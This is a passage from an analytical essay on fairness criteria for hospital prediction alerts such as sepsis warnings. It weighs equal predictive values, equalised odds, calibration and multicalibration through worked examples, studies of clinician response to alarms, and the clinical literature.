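Pfohl and colleagues start from the idea that a fair model gives every group the same expected utility, or average benefit. In simplified form, a correct classification has a utility of 1, a false alarm carries a penalty of α₀, and a missed case carries a penalty of α₁.

Comparing whole groups is often unhelpful, because a sicker group has more cases to miss and so a lower average even if the model works equally well for it. The framework therefore allows comparisons within strata, which are subsets of patients that cut across the groups. One option is to divide patients by their true outcome:

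- Average utility of patients with the condition = 1 − α₁ × (1 − sensitivity)
- Average utility of patients without the condition = 1 − α₀ × (1 − specificity)

The costs are the same for everyone, so these averages match across groups exactly when sensitivity and specificity do. That is equalised odds. The other option is to divide patients by what the model predicted:

- Average utility of patients with an alert = 1 − α₀ × (1 − PPV)
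- Average utility of patients without an alert = 1 − α₁ × (1 − NPV)

Now the averages match across groups if and only if PPV and NPV do, which is predictive value parity. Pfohl and colleagues do not write out this second case, saying only that other criteria follow from "appropriate conditioning sets" and a suitable utility function.

In the worked example, suppose a missed case costs 0.9 and a false alarm 0.1.

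| Average utility | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Patients without the condition | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Patients with an alert | 0.967 | 0.947 |
| Patients without an alert | 0.953 | 0.978 |
| All patients | 0.956 | 0.973 |

The same model is fair by the first two rows and unfair by the next two, and the framework has no rule for choosing which rows to use.

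It also leaves out the clinician. A true alert counts as a full benefit even if nobody responds to it, and Pfohl and colleagues admit that their utility function ignores limited capacity. Replacing sensitivity with effective sensitivity in the formula for patients with the condition corrects this. If clinicians respond in proportion to each group's PPV, effective sensitivity is 53% in A and 38% in B, and the average utility of sick patients drops to 0.58 in A and 0.44 in B.

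So dismissal is a reason to care about effective sensitivity, not really a reason to change the strata. Equal PPV is at most a means to effective sensitivity.

### Whether equal predictive values are fair in themselves

Equal predictive values might also be fair for their own sake, regardless of how clinicians respond. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) identify the beliefs this view requires. Pfohl and colleagues cite them for the idea of strata.

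Heidari and colleagues draw on theories of equality of opportunity, which separate what people are accountable for from circumstances such as race. Opportunity is equal if people who are alike in what they are accountable for have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances. Equalised odds fits this pattern if people are accountable for their true outcome and the prediction benefits or harms them. Predictive value parity fits it if people are instead accountable for what the model predicts and the true outcome benefits or harms them.

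The swap makes sense in one of their examples. Software uses students' study habits to predict whether they will pass a hard oral exam, and anyone who fails must wait a year to try again. Students are responsible for how they study, and a prediction benefits them only if they pass. Fair predictions should then be right equally often for students of every race.

A hospital alert differs on both counts. Patients aren't accountable for the blood pressure and laboratory results behind their predicted risk, and the alert itself matters to them because it can bring a nurse to the bedside. One could argue without appealing to accountability that patients at equal risk have an equal claim on the nurse's attention. But that argument supports calibration more than equal PPV, which averages over patients at different risks. When Heidari and colleagues discuss a medical case, an invasive examination,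 they in effect want equal error rates across races, so that patients with the disease have the same chance of receiving the examination and patients without the disease have the same chance of avoiding it.

The case for equal predictive values in hospitals therefore has to rest on how clinicians respond. It needs roughly these premises:

1. Clinicians respond less to alerts that are less reliable.
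2. They notice differences in reliability between groups of patients.
3. They don't have the capacity to act on every alert.
4. Equal predictive values, or calibrated risks, remove the reason to respond unequally.
5. The improvement in responses outweighs the true alerts lost by changing the model.

It helps to test them on a definite remedy. Suppose the hospital in the worked example raises the threshold for group B until B's alerts are as reliable as A's. The cost in true alerts depends on the model. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow two bell curves of equal width, the change looks like this:

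| Group B | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 80 | 62 |
| False alerts | 90 | 31 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 62% |
| PPV | 47.1% | 66.7% |

### Responding less to unreliable alerts

People in laboratories mostly respond less to alarms that are less reliable, although on wards the severity of the condition also affects how people respond. The best reason to doubt that this leads clinicians to dismiss alerts is that they can check an alert before deciding what to do.

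Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how much checking alarms helps. In four experiments, 256 participants did a quality control task with the help of an alarm while also working on other tasks. They varied the alarm's PPV from 10% to 90% by changing only how common faults were, just as groups A and B differ only in their base rates. When participants could not check an alarm and half or fewer of the alarms were true, most of them left many alarms unanswered. This effect was much smaller when they could check the alarm against other data. Making the check more laborious did not change that result, but giving participants an additional task did.

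A nurse can nearly always check the patient, so outright dismissal may be rarer than the older experiments suggest. But nurses often have several other tasks, and for many alerts the check is itself the response the hospital wants. If nurses go to the bedside less often for one group, the sick patients in that group lose some of the benefit of the alerts.

The size of the effect may also depend on how high the PPV is to begin with. Manzey and colleagues report that participants in the experiment by Getty and colleagues mostly responded at once when the PPV was 39% or higher, and were clearly slower only at 25%. If clinicians behave like that, raising a group's PPV from 47% to 67% would change their responses very little. Raising it from 20% to 40% might change them a lot, and the PPVs of real sepsis alerts are closer to that range.

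### Noticing differences between groups

The weakest premise is that clinicians learn a separate positive predictive value (PPV) for each group of patients. Manzey and colleagues argue that people can learn an alarm's predictive values from experience, but their participants had only one alarm with one PPV to learn. A nurse would have to learn several PPVs from the same messages on the same phone, and no study has shown that clinicians do this. The racial gaps in overrides are small, and nobody has linked them to the alerts' accuracy.

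If clinicians do not tell the groups apart, raising B's threshold backfires by creating a gap in effective sensitivity. At the original thresholds, effective sensitivity would be 47% in both groups. After the change, 66.7% of alerts in each group would be correct, so clinicians would respond to 66.7% of them. Effective sensitivity would then rise to 53% in A and fall to 41% in B.

Some gaps are wide enough to notice, though. A clinician could distinguish the gap between PPVs of 5% and 23% in the Stanford age groups from chance after learning the outcomes of roughly 30 alerts per group. The widest gap between the racial and ethnic groups, 13% versus 17%, would take about 800 per group. Clinicians could plausibly learn to distrust alerts about young adults. They seem much less likely to learn from experience to distrust alerts about Hispanic patients in particular, unless the model were also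 less accurate for them. That could happen if the model were trained on too few patients from that group, which is the case Rajkomar and colleagues had in mind.

### Too little time for every alert

Limited capacity gives clinicians a reason to favour one group even if they are neither tired nor biased. Suppose staff in the worked example can answer only half of the 410 alerts, and each alert shows the patient's group but not the predicted risk.

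| How staff choose 205 alerts | Cases found in A | Cases found in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 |
| Group A first | 137 of 200 (68%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 137 |
| Group B first | 23 of 200 (12%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 103 |

To find as many sick patients as possible, staff would have to answer only alerts about A. They would find 17 more cases than by choosing alerts at random, but nobody in B would get a response, even though the model satisfies equalised odds.

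With B's threshold raised, 333 alerts remain, and two thirds of them are true in both groups. Any 205 of them contain about 137 cases on average, so favouring A no longer finds more cases. If staff choose alerts at random, they find 49% of the cases in A and 38% of those in B. The best argument for equal PPV under limited capacity is that it removes the conflict between finding the most cases and giving both groups a chance.

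B gains only if staff would otherwise have favoured A. If they had been choosing at random, B would fall from 40% to 38%. The hospital could also tell staff to answer alerts in the order they arrive, or reserve some of their time for each group, and accept finding fewer cases overall. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) treats this as a choice for the hospital to make openly. When capacity forces the threshold above the clinically best one, the hospital can pick the thresholds that do the most good in total, or keep the threshold closer to the best one for the group the system serves worst. The paper suggests plotting the options for which no alternative is better on both counts.

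Many wards do not face this problem. Staff on the CHARTwatch ward in Toronto received two or three alerts a day and probably had time for each of them. Capacity is more likely to run out in a service that takes referrals from a whole hospital.

Calibration helps less than equal PPV here. The model could correctly give every alerted patient in A a risk of 66.7% and every alerted patient in B a risk of 47.1%, and a team working down the list from the top would still see only patients in A. A model that distinguished better between individuals would put some of B's patients near the top, but the group with fewer high-risk patients would still tend to get less attention.

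Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) recognise this in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. They came to favour calibrated models with thresholds based on the benefits and harms of treatment, and they warn that comparing PPV, like comparing error rates, is likely to mislead when a condition is more common in one group. This seems to retreat from half of the 2019 suggestion, but they studied statins, which lower cholesterol, and assumed that a hospital could treat everyone above the threshold. Where a service can take only a fixed number of patients, they expect some groups to miss out on more benefit than others even if the risks are calibrated. Pfohl and colleagues again assumed unlimited capacity in 2025, so neither later paper settles the limited-capacity case that the 2019 sentence was about.

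### Removing the reason to respond unequally

A bare alert shows no predicted risk, so a nurse has to guess from the patient's group whether it is true. If the PPV is the same in every group, knowing the group no longer helps the nurse guess.

However, a nurse who has stopped looking at alerts about B may not find out that they have improved. The hospital could announce the new figures, but that might not persuade clinicians whose distrust was never based on the alerts' accuracy.

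Calibration matters more if the alert displays a predicted risk. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. If the same score meant a different risk for Black defendants than for white defendants, judges would have an incentive to consider race when they read it. Calibrated scores remove that incentive. Likewise, a nurse who sees calibrated risks can give less attention to a patient with a low score without giving less to the patient's whole group.

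The example from the previous section, with 100 alerts in each group, shows the difference. In group A, 50 of the alerted patients have a 30% risk and 50 have a 70% risk, while in group B, 90 have a 30% risk and 10 have a 70% risk. Each group has 100 sick patients in total. Suppose nurses respond in proportion to the displayed risk, or in proportion to the group's PPV if no risk is displayed.

| | Group A | Group B |
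|---|---|---|
| Response to a patient at 70% risk, bare alert | 50% | 34% |
| Response to a patient at 70% risk, risk displayed | 70% | 70% |
| Response to a patient at 30% risk, bare alert | 50% | 34% |
| Response to a patient at 30% risk, risk displayed | 30% | 30% |
| Sick patients acted on, bare alert | 25 | 12 |
| Sick patients acted on, risk displayed | 29 | 13 |

Displaying the risk doubles the chance that nurses respond to B's highest-risk patients, because nurses no longer judge them by their group's low average. Both groups do better overall. But nurses still act on more than twice as many sick patients in A as in B, because A's sick patients tend to have higher predicted risks. Calibration therefore removes the reason to treat two patients at the same risk differently, but doesn't equalize effective sensitivity.

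Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, conclude that whether unequal calibration is unfair depends on how people use the score. In one example, Ann and Bob use a film recommender that shows how likely they are to enjoy each film, and both watch anything above 50%. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men, so Bob watches some films he should have skipped and skips some he would have enjoyed. In the other example, a judge decides on parole using only a label of high or low risk, and the people harmed are those who stay in prison but would not have reoffended. If error rates are equal for men and women, the average harm is equal too, even if the label is less reliable for one sex. Loi and Heitz find discrimination in the first example but not in the second.

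A bare alert resembles the judge's label in the parole example, but nurses can ignore an alert, whereas each label leads to a fixed decision. If nurses ignore more of the true alerts about one group, equal error rates no longer mean equal harm. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that unequal PPVs are harmless.

Displayed risks must also be right for each group, which may require the model to use group membership. *Designing equitable algorithms* describes a diabetes model that does not use race or ethnicity. Under this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have one expected to do them more harm than good. A clinician who noticed these errors would have good reason to read the same score differently for the two groups.

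Pleiss and colleagues note that even with perfect calibration, users may treat equal scores differently because of their own biases. Clinicians may also pay little attention to the displayed risk. If they ignore it, an alert that shows a risk works like one that doesn't, and the group's PPV matters again.

### What equal NPV would add

Pfohl and colleagues propose equalising NPV as well as PPV. It is not obvious why they include NPV, since clinicians dismiss alerts and NPV describes patients without alerts.

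The most likely reason is that staff also draw conclusions from the absence of an alert. In the thought experiment by Rajkomar and colleagues, a team relies on the system to find deteriorating patients and does not realise that it misses more African Americans. If NPV were equal across groups, a patient without an alert would be equally likely to be well in every group.

But staff are unlikely to learn that the absence of an alert is less reassuring for one group. Manzey and colleagues used alarms with NPVs from 98% down to 41%, whereas the second Epic sepsis model had an NPV between 97% and 99% at every site. In the worked example, the NPVs are 94.7% and 97.6%. To notice that difference, a nurse would have to learn the outcomes of about 360 patients without an alert in each group, compared with about 50 alerts for the difference in PPV.

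NPV is also a poor measure of the harm in the thought experiment, which comes from missed patients. In the worked example, group B has the higher NPV only because fewer of its patients are sick. The model misses the same share of sick patients in both groups. If the worry is that staff trust the absence of an alert too much, equal sensitivity addresses it more directly.

### Alerts gained and alerts lost

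Raising B's threshold removes true alerts for certain in return for better responses that may or may not follow. The change pays off for B's sick patients if

- New sensitivity × new response rate > old sensitivity × old response rate

Suppose clinicians respond to each group's alerts at a rate equal to the group's PPV, as most students did in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues. Group B starts with a sensitivity of 80% and a response rate of 47.1%, so clinicians act on 38% of its cases. If the PPV and the response rate rise to 66.7%, clinicians act on more of B's cases only if sensitivity stays above about 56% (80% × 47.1 / 66.7).

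With the bell curves assumed earlier, sensitivity falls to 62%, so the change narrowly passes the test. Clinicians act on 41 of B's 100 cases instead of 38. They also respond 62 times in B instead of 80, which leaves some time for other patients. Effective sensitivity in A is still 53%, so most of the gap remains.

Of the 80 sick patients in B who used to trigger an alert, 18 no longer do. Those 18 lose a 47% chance of a response, while the chance for the other 62 rises from 47% to 67%. Nurses often learn nothing new from an alert about an obviously ill patient, but the 18 have the lowest predicted risks of the 80 and may be the patients whom staff are least likely to notice without an alert. If so, counting responses overstates the benefit of the change, and the three extra responses could easily be worth less than the 18 lost alerts.

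On these numbers, requiring equal NPV as well would defeat the purpose of parity by making B worse off. Matching both of A's predictive values would require lowering B's sensitivity to 51%, below the break-even point. Clinicians would then act on 34 of B's cases, four fewer than if the hospital had done nothing, even though they respond exactly as the argument's proponents hope.

If the hospital instead equalised PPV by making A's alerts worse, A's effective sensitivity would fall from 53% to 38%, the same as B's, and nobody would benefit. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Heidari and colleagues note that a disadvantaged group may care more about how well it does than about how it compares with others. Equal PPV is worth pursuing only if it comes from better alerts about B. If a more accurate model kept all 80 true alerts and raised only 40 false ones, B's effective sensitivity would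 also be 53%. Removing useless alerts of other kinds might also improve responses, without losing any of B's true alerts about this condition.

This argument assumes that the response rate rises with the PPV. If clinicians respond to 70% of alerts regardless of reliability, which is about what happened on the Toronto ward, raising B's threshold cuts effective sensitivity from 56% to 43%. The response rate would have to rise from 70% to 90% to make up for the lost alerts. If clinicians already respond to more than about 78% of B's true alerts, raising the threshold would reach fewer sick patients even if clinicians responded to every remaining alert. A hospital can measure its response rate to B's true alerts before raising the threshold.

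## Equalising predictive values and calibrating by group: methods and costs

Raising group B's threshold in the worked example removed 18 of the group's 80 true alerts. A better method might do less damage. Computer scientists have worked out the least damaging ways to equalise predictive values, but they have mostly tested them on data about defendants and incomes and on photographs of faces. Calibration by group has a stronger record in medicine, including a test on more than a million patients.

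### A separate threshold for each group

A hospital that wants equal PPV can keep its model and change only the thresholds. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, give a procedure for finding them. For two groups of patients, it works roughly like this:

1. Estimate every patient's risk, using group membership as well as the other data.
2. Decide how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.
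3. Pick a trial threshold for group A and calculate A's PPV.
4. Find the threshold that gives B the same PPV. A higher threshold generally means a higher PPV, so a computer can close in on the right value by repeatedly halving the range.
5. Add up the cost of the missed cases and false alarms in both groups.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with other trial thresholds, and keep the cheapest pair.

The model described earlier raises 100 alerts in each group at a threshold of 25%. Raising B's PPV to A's 50% means withdrawing the alerts for 80 of B's 90 patients at 30% risk. All 90 have the same score, so the hospital would have to choose at random which ten keep their alerts.

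| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about patients at 70% risk | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Alerts about patients at 30% risk | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| True alerts | 50 | 34 | 10 |
| PPV | 50% | 34% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 34% | 10% |
| Sick patients acted on, if the response rate equals the PPV | 25 | 12 | 5 |

All of A's patients at 30% risk keep their alerts, but a patient in B with the same risk has a one in nine chance of keeping theirs. The change also fails to achieve its own aim. Even if clinicians respond exactly in proportion to the PPV, they now reach five of B's 100 sick patients instead of 12. B's PPV was lower because fewer of its patients were far above the threshold (infra-marginality), and no choice of threshold can increase the number of high-risk patients.

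The hospital could instead lower A's PPV to 34% by adding alerts for 56 of A's patients below the threshold. Their average risk is under 6%, so only about three of them would have the condition. A 25% threshold implies that finding a sick patient is worth three false alarms. By that measure, adding the alerts in A does as much harm as 44 false alarms, while withdrawing the alerts in B does as much as 16. The procedure would therefore withdraw B's alerts, and all the harm from equalising PPV would fall on the group it was meant to help.

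In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) note a similar problem in lending. If fewer members of a disadvantaged group are creditworthy, equal PPV can require a higher threshold for that group than for the privileged one. They call this "blatantly unfair".

They also show when separate thresholds can equalise PPV. If a calibrated model gives everyone in a group the same risk, that risk is the group's base rate, and the group's PPV will equal it whatever the hospital does. If the model is calibrated and uses the same range of scores in both groups, the hospital can choose any shared PPV between the higher of the two base rates and the highest score. A single threshold generally can't equalise PPV unless the hospital raises alerts only about patients with the highest score.

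When capacity is limited, equal PPV does not determine how many alerts each group should get. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, prove that once the number of alerts and the shared PPV are fixed, every division of the alerts between the groups does the same total good. If staff can answer 100 alerts and two thirds are true in each group, they will find about 67 sick patients whether the alerts are split evenly between A and B or 99 are about A and one is about B. Both splits satisfy the criterion, which is awkward for the 2019 suggestion by Pfohl and colleagues, since that suggestion was partly about limited capacity.

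### When the best rule leaves out the sickest patients

If a hospital raised an alert about every patient in a group, the group's PPV would equal its base rate. Raising the alert threshold to exclude lower-risk patients can only increase the PPV. To get a PPV below the base rate, the hospital would have to withhold alerts about the patients at highest risk.

Equal PPV can require this, although it sounds like something no hospital would do. Suppose a large group has 1,000 patients, half with a 50% risk and half with a 10% risk. A small group has 100 patients, 40 with an 80% risk and 60 with a 40% risk. The hospital wants alerts for every patient with a risk above 30%.

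| | Large group | Small group, 30% threshold | Small group, equal PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about the group's higher-risk patients | 500 of 500 | 40 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Alerts about the group's lower-risk patients | 0 of 500 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| True alerts | 250 | 56 | 40 |
| PPV | 50% | 56% | 50% |

No threshold can raise the large group's PPV above 50%, so the small group's PPV has to fall. Every patient in the small group already triggers an alert, so the hospital can lower that group's PPV only by withdrawing alerts. It has to withdraw them for 20 patients with an 80% risk while keeping them for all 60 patients with a 40% risk.

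Baumann and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of a bank that gains 7 from each repaid loan and loses 3 from each default. In the smaller group, 60% of applicants would repay. The most profitable policy with equal PPV was to lend to everyone in that group whose chance of repaying was 84% or less and refuse everyone above that. The bank could have avoided this by setting a stricter standard for the other group, but that group was ten times as large, so turning down its applicants would have cost more.

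A hospital can check for this danger in advance. According to Zeng and colleagues, ordinary thresholds are the best way to equalise PPV as long as every group's PPV is at least as high as the highest base rate of any group. These PPVs are measured at the threshold the hospital would use if it ignored fairness. The condition always holds if no group's base rate exceeds that threshold. If the condition doesn't hold, they recommend considering a different fairness criterion.

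Sepsis alerts will usually pass this test. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, even the lowest PPV (13%) was well above the highest rate of sepsis (7.1%). Perverse selection is a more realistic worry for common outcomes.

Requiring equal PPV barely reduced accuracy in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues. In one simulation, where the two groups had base rates of 20% and 60%, the best rule with equal PPV classified 77.8% of people correctly, compared with 78.1% for the best rule without it. Their method also lost almost no accuracy on real data about incomes and reoffending. But accuracy is a poor guide to the harm in a hospital, where most patients do not have the condition. When the hospital in the worked example raised B's threshold, 18 sick patients lost their alerts, yet accuracy in B rose from 89% to 93% because 59 false alerts also disappeared.

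### Equal NPV by lottery or by deferral

Full predictive value parity, which requires equal PPV and equal NPV, is harder to achieve. With the higher threshold, B has 93 alerts and the same PPV as A, but its NPV is 95.8%, compared with 94.7% for A. To match A on both, the number of alerts in B must fall to 77. The hospital could withdraw 16 of the 93 alerts at random, which on average leaves the PPV unchanged. Raising the threshold further would instead push B's PPV above A's.

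About one in six of B's patients above the threshold would lose their alert in this lottery, and some of them would be at higher risk than patients who kept theirs. Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule with equal PPV and NPV selects some lower-risk people over higher-risk ones in every group but one, so the hospital can't avoid this by finding a better rule.

Canetti and colleagues suggest giving each group two thresholds and leaving some cases undecided. The system raises an alert for patients who score above the upper threshold, raises none for those below the lower one, and refers everyone in between to another process, such as a nurse who reads the chart. If the model is calibrated and uses the same scores in both groups, the hospital can always choose thresholds that equalise both PPV and NPV among the patients the system classifies.

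They tried this on the COMPAS data and had to defer fewer than 20% of cases. The resulting rule was still much stricter for Black defendants than for white ones. They could also equalise sensitivity and specificity among the decided cases by giving the two groups' scores the same distribution, but one version of this deferred 67% of cases.

Deferral is attractive when a better decision-maker has time to spare, which is seldom true on a ward with too many alerts. In the worked example, deferring 20% of the 2,000 patients would add 400 reviews, nearly as many as the 410 alerts that staff already receive. The guarantee covers only the patients whom the system classifies, so care could still be unequal if nurses reviewed the deferred patients less carefully in one group.

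### Recalibrating the risks of one group

Calibration within groups requires a change to the predicted risks. A common method fits a simple equation to each group's records:

- Log-odds of the new risk = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the old risk

The intercept *a* moves all the group's risks up or down. The slope *b* spreads them out if the old risks were too similar, or pulls them together if they were too extreme. When groups differ only in how common the condition is, changing the intercept is enough. In the worked example, one version of the model gave every alerted patient a risk of 58.5%. Multiplying the odds by 1.42 in group A and 0.63 in group B corrects the risks to 66.7% and 47.1%.

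*Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* recalibrated four risk models by adjusting their intercepts and slopes in three cohorts: African migrants in Europe, middle-aged people in Soweto and residents of northern Sweden. This corrected the models' systematic errors in every cohort. After recalibration, the average gap between predicted and observed risk among the African migrants was 1.2 percentage points for the best model and 2.2 for the worst.

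As long as the slope is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in a group in the same order, so it can't help a model that fails to tell B's sick patients from its healthy ones. It can also change who triggers an alert. In the worked example, the alerts would stay the same with a 20% threshold, but a 50% threshold would remove all 170 alerts about B, including 80 true ones, because the corrected risk is 47.1%. That is the right result if 50% reflects the real balance of benefit and harm, but it might surprise a hospital that expected recalibration to help B.

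*Against reflexive recalibration* objects to making these adjustments without asking why the model was wrong. The Framingham model, which predicts heart disease, overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and underestimated it for Indigenous Australians. Researchers corrected it by substituting each population's own incidence and average risk factors, but did not discuss what had caused the errors. The cause matters when, for example, doctors miss many cases of a disease in one group. The recorded rate will then be too low, and recalibrating to it would lower the group's predicted risks and remove alerts that its patients need.

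### Calibrating many overlapping groups

Every patient belongs to several groups, and a model can be calibrated for each group but wrong where the groups overlap. Suppose a model gives everyone a 20% risk, and there are equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If the true rates are 30%, 10%, 10% and 30% respectively, the average is 20% among women, among men, among Black patients and among white patients. The model is then calibrated for all four groups, but its estimate is off by ten percentage points for every combination of race and sex.

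Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed an algorithm called multicalibration to find and correct such errors. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* describes a version that works on the predictions of a finished model. In outline:

1. List the groups of interest, including overlaps such as Asian women.
2. Divide the predicted risks into bands, such as 0 to 10%.
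3. In each band of each group, compare the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the outcome.
4. Where the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance, shift the predictions to remove the difference.
5. Repeat until every difference is within the tolerance.

The corrections have to be repeated because correcting the predicted risks of Asian women also changes the averages for all women and all Asian patients. The process eventually ends because each correction reduces the average squared error on the data used, and this error can't fall below zero.

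The hard part is choosing how small a group to correct. The emergency admissions study used a tolerance of one percentage point and ignored any band of a group that held less than 0.1% of patients. In a database of 100,000 patients, the smallest bands it corrected would hold 100. If 7% of such patients had the outcome, chance would typically move the observed rate in a band that size by about 2.5 percentage points, so the algorithm would often correct errors that did not exist. A one-point tolerance can also be too loose for rare conditions. Only 0.7% of the youngest patients in the Boston sepsis study had sepsis, which is less than the tolerance itself.

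The largest clinical test is by Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*. They applied the Pooled Cohort Equations, which predict cardiovascular disease, to 1,021,041 patients, and FRAX, which predicts bone fractures, to 1,116,324. They defined subgroups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both models were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in a substantial portion of the subgroups.

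After the team applied an adapted version of multicalibration, the variance of the subgroups' overall calibration fell by 98.8% for the cardiovascular model and 94.3% for the fracture model. Variance is a squared quantity, so these percentages slightly overstate how much the spread narrowed. The standard deviation still fell substantially, to about a ninth of its original value for the cardiovascular model and a quarter for the fracture model.

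The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* reports that Barda and colleagues tested the result on the 30% of patients whose data they had not used to train the algorithm. The improvement was therefore not just from fitting noise. But all the patients came from one health organisation, Clalit in Israel, and each subgroup had to have at least 5,000 members. Most hospitals could not form many subgroups of that size, and even a large subgroup may have few cases. The youngest group in the Boston study had more than 7,000 hospitalisations but only 54 cases of sepsis, and a count that small can easily be off by 14% through chance.

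A hospital with too few patients could borrow rates from elsewhere, but these are useful only if they apply to its own patients. In 2020, *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* used multicalibration to match a baseline model to published death rates by age and sex, because no suitable individual records of COVID-19 patients were available. The paper dropped a plan to do the same for other illnesses because of doubts about the quality of the Chinese data.

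### Why ordinary training often calibrates groups

Hospitals may not always need a special algorithm. Zeng and colleagues cite a result by Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), who showed that a model's calibration error within groups is limited by how far the model falls short of the best possible predictions. The reason is easiest to see with squared error, one of the measures that training can minimise. For patients with the same true risk:

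- Average squared error = true risk × (1 − true risk) + (predicted risk − true risk)²

No model can reduce the first part without better information about the patients. The second part is zero only when the predicted risk is correct. If a model gives A's patients a 58.5% risk when their true risk is 66.7%, raising the prediction reduces its error, provided its inputs identify which patients belong to A. Ordinary training therefore pushes a model towards calibration within groups, even without a fairness constraint, but not towards equal PPV or equal error rates.

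Training may leave a small group's predictions miscalibrated because correcting them would hardly reduce the average error. Suppose a group makes up 1% of patients and its predictions are all ten percentage points too high. This adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error (1% × 0.1²). If 10% of all patients have the condition, a model that gave everyone a 10% risk would have an average squared error of 0.09, about 900 times as much.

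Training also can't correct a group's risks if nothing in the data reveals which patients belong to the group.

Calibration can also fail when a hospital adopts a model trained elsewhere. Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, tested a Stanford model that predicts which patients will still be receiving opioids three to six months after surgery. That outcome occurred in 14.7% of the Stanford patients and 34.3% of 397,150 patients in the US veterans' health system. The chance that the model ranked a random patient with the outcome above one without it fell from 74% at Stanford to 70% among the veterans. For veterans who had received opioids in the year before surgery, the model underestimated risks below 60%.

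Retraining on the veterans' data raised the ranking figure to 82%, but differences between groups remained. Naderalvojoud and colleagues emphasise that for patients with earlier opioid use, the threshold at which the model became useful was about 20% at Stanford but about 50% among veterans. They suggest that such patients may need their own threshold or model.

The shift is real, but it is weaker evidence for separate thresholds than it seems. They located it by finding the threshold at which treating everybody has a net benefit (true positives minus weighted false positives) of zero, which always equals the group's base rate. About half of these veterans must therefore have gone on to prolonged use, compared with about a fifth at Stanford. If treatment is worthwhile above a 20% risk, that applies equally to veterans and Stanford patients. But because about half of the veterans went on to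 prolonged use, the hospital might do nearly as well by treating all of them without using the model.

Equal PPV could also be dangerous for this kind of outcome. If the base rate is 50% among patients with earlier opioid use, and the PPV in the other group is below 50%, the condition from Zeng and colleagues fails. The best rule with equal PPV might then fail to flag some of the highest-risk patients.

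### Fairness penalties and the use of race

Designers can also build fairness into training. They add a penalty for unequal treatment to the usual measure of error:

- Quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × unfairness

A larger λ trades more accuracy for equality. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested penalties of varying strength on 25 combinations of database, clinical outcome and protected attribute. The penalties worsened several measures of performance within groups in almost every combination. Their effect on how equal calibration was across groups varied between combinations.

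These penalties targeted differences in the distribution of predicted risks, either among all patients or among patients with the same outcome. The experiments are evidence about what is lost by enforcing equalised odds and similar criteria, but they do not show what a penalty for unequal PPV would do. They do support calibration over equal error rates, because training for accuracy already tends to produce calibrated risks, whereas the penalties made the models' predictions less accurate.

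A hospital system in New York took a simpler approach with a model that predicts depression after childbirth. In *Preparing for the bedside*, Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) compared five ways of making the model fairer between white and other patients. Two removed race from the model or set it to zero, and three gave some patients more weight in training. Leaving race out gave the best combination of accuracy and fairness, and the team adopted it. The hospital's reviewers had also questioned whether clinicians could interpret race sensibly if the alert listed it as a reason for the prediction.

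The team measured PPV but counted two groups as equal if their PPVs were within ten percentage points. For a sepsis alert, that would allow a PPV of 15% in one group and 24% in another, so staff would have to check nearly seven alerts to find one case in the first group and about four in the second. A clinician could plausibly notice that difference. Leaving race out of a model can also make its risk estimates less accurate, as it did for Asian patients in the diabetes model described earlier.

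Using race to set a patient's threshold or risk score may also breach discrimination law in some countries, and doctors disagree about whether it is ethical. Kanis defends separate fracture scores in *Race specific FRAX models are evidence based and support equitable care*, but notes that Black Americans have a much higher risk of fracture than Black populations in Africa, so the same racial label can mean different risks in different places. Removing race from fracture scores may make only a modest practical difference. ReachMD's *Evaluating the Impact of a Race-Neutral US FRAX Model on Osteoporosis Treatment* (2025) reports that doing so changed net treatment eligibility by less than 5%, with more Black, Hispanic and Asian patients qualifying and slightly fewer white patients.

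## Rival criteria: equal sensitivity and net benefit

A patient who is about to deteriorate has a claim to be found, and it is hard to see why that claim should weaken because many alerts about the patient's group are false. In the worked example, 18 sick patients in group B lost their alerts when the hospital raised the group's threshold. They had done nothing to make the alerts unreliable and just happened to belong to a group in which most people are healthy.

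Equal sensitivity would protect patients who develop sepsis. People who knew they would develop sepsis, but not which group they would belong to, would want a good chance of detection in both groups. False alarms about other patients would matter to them only if staff became less responsive as a result. A missed case of sepsis also does far more harm than a false alarm. If clinicians dismiss true alerts about group B, the hospital can try to change how they respond or redesign the alerts, rather than withdraw the alerts and make patients bear the consequences of a failing of the staff.

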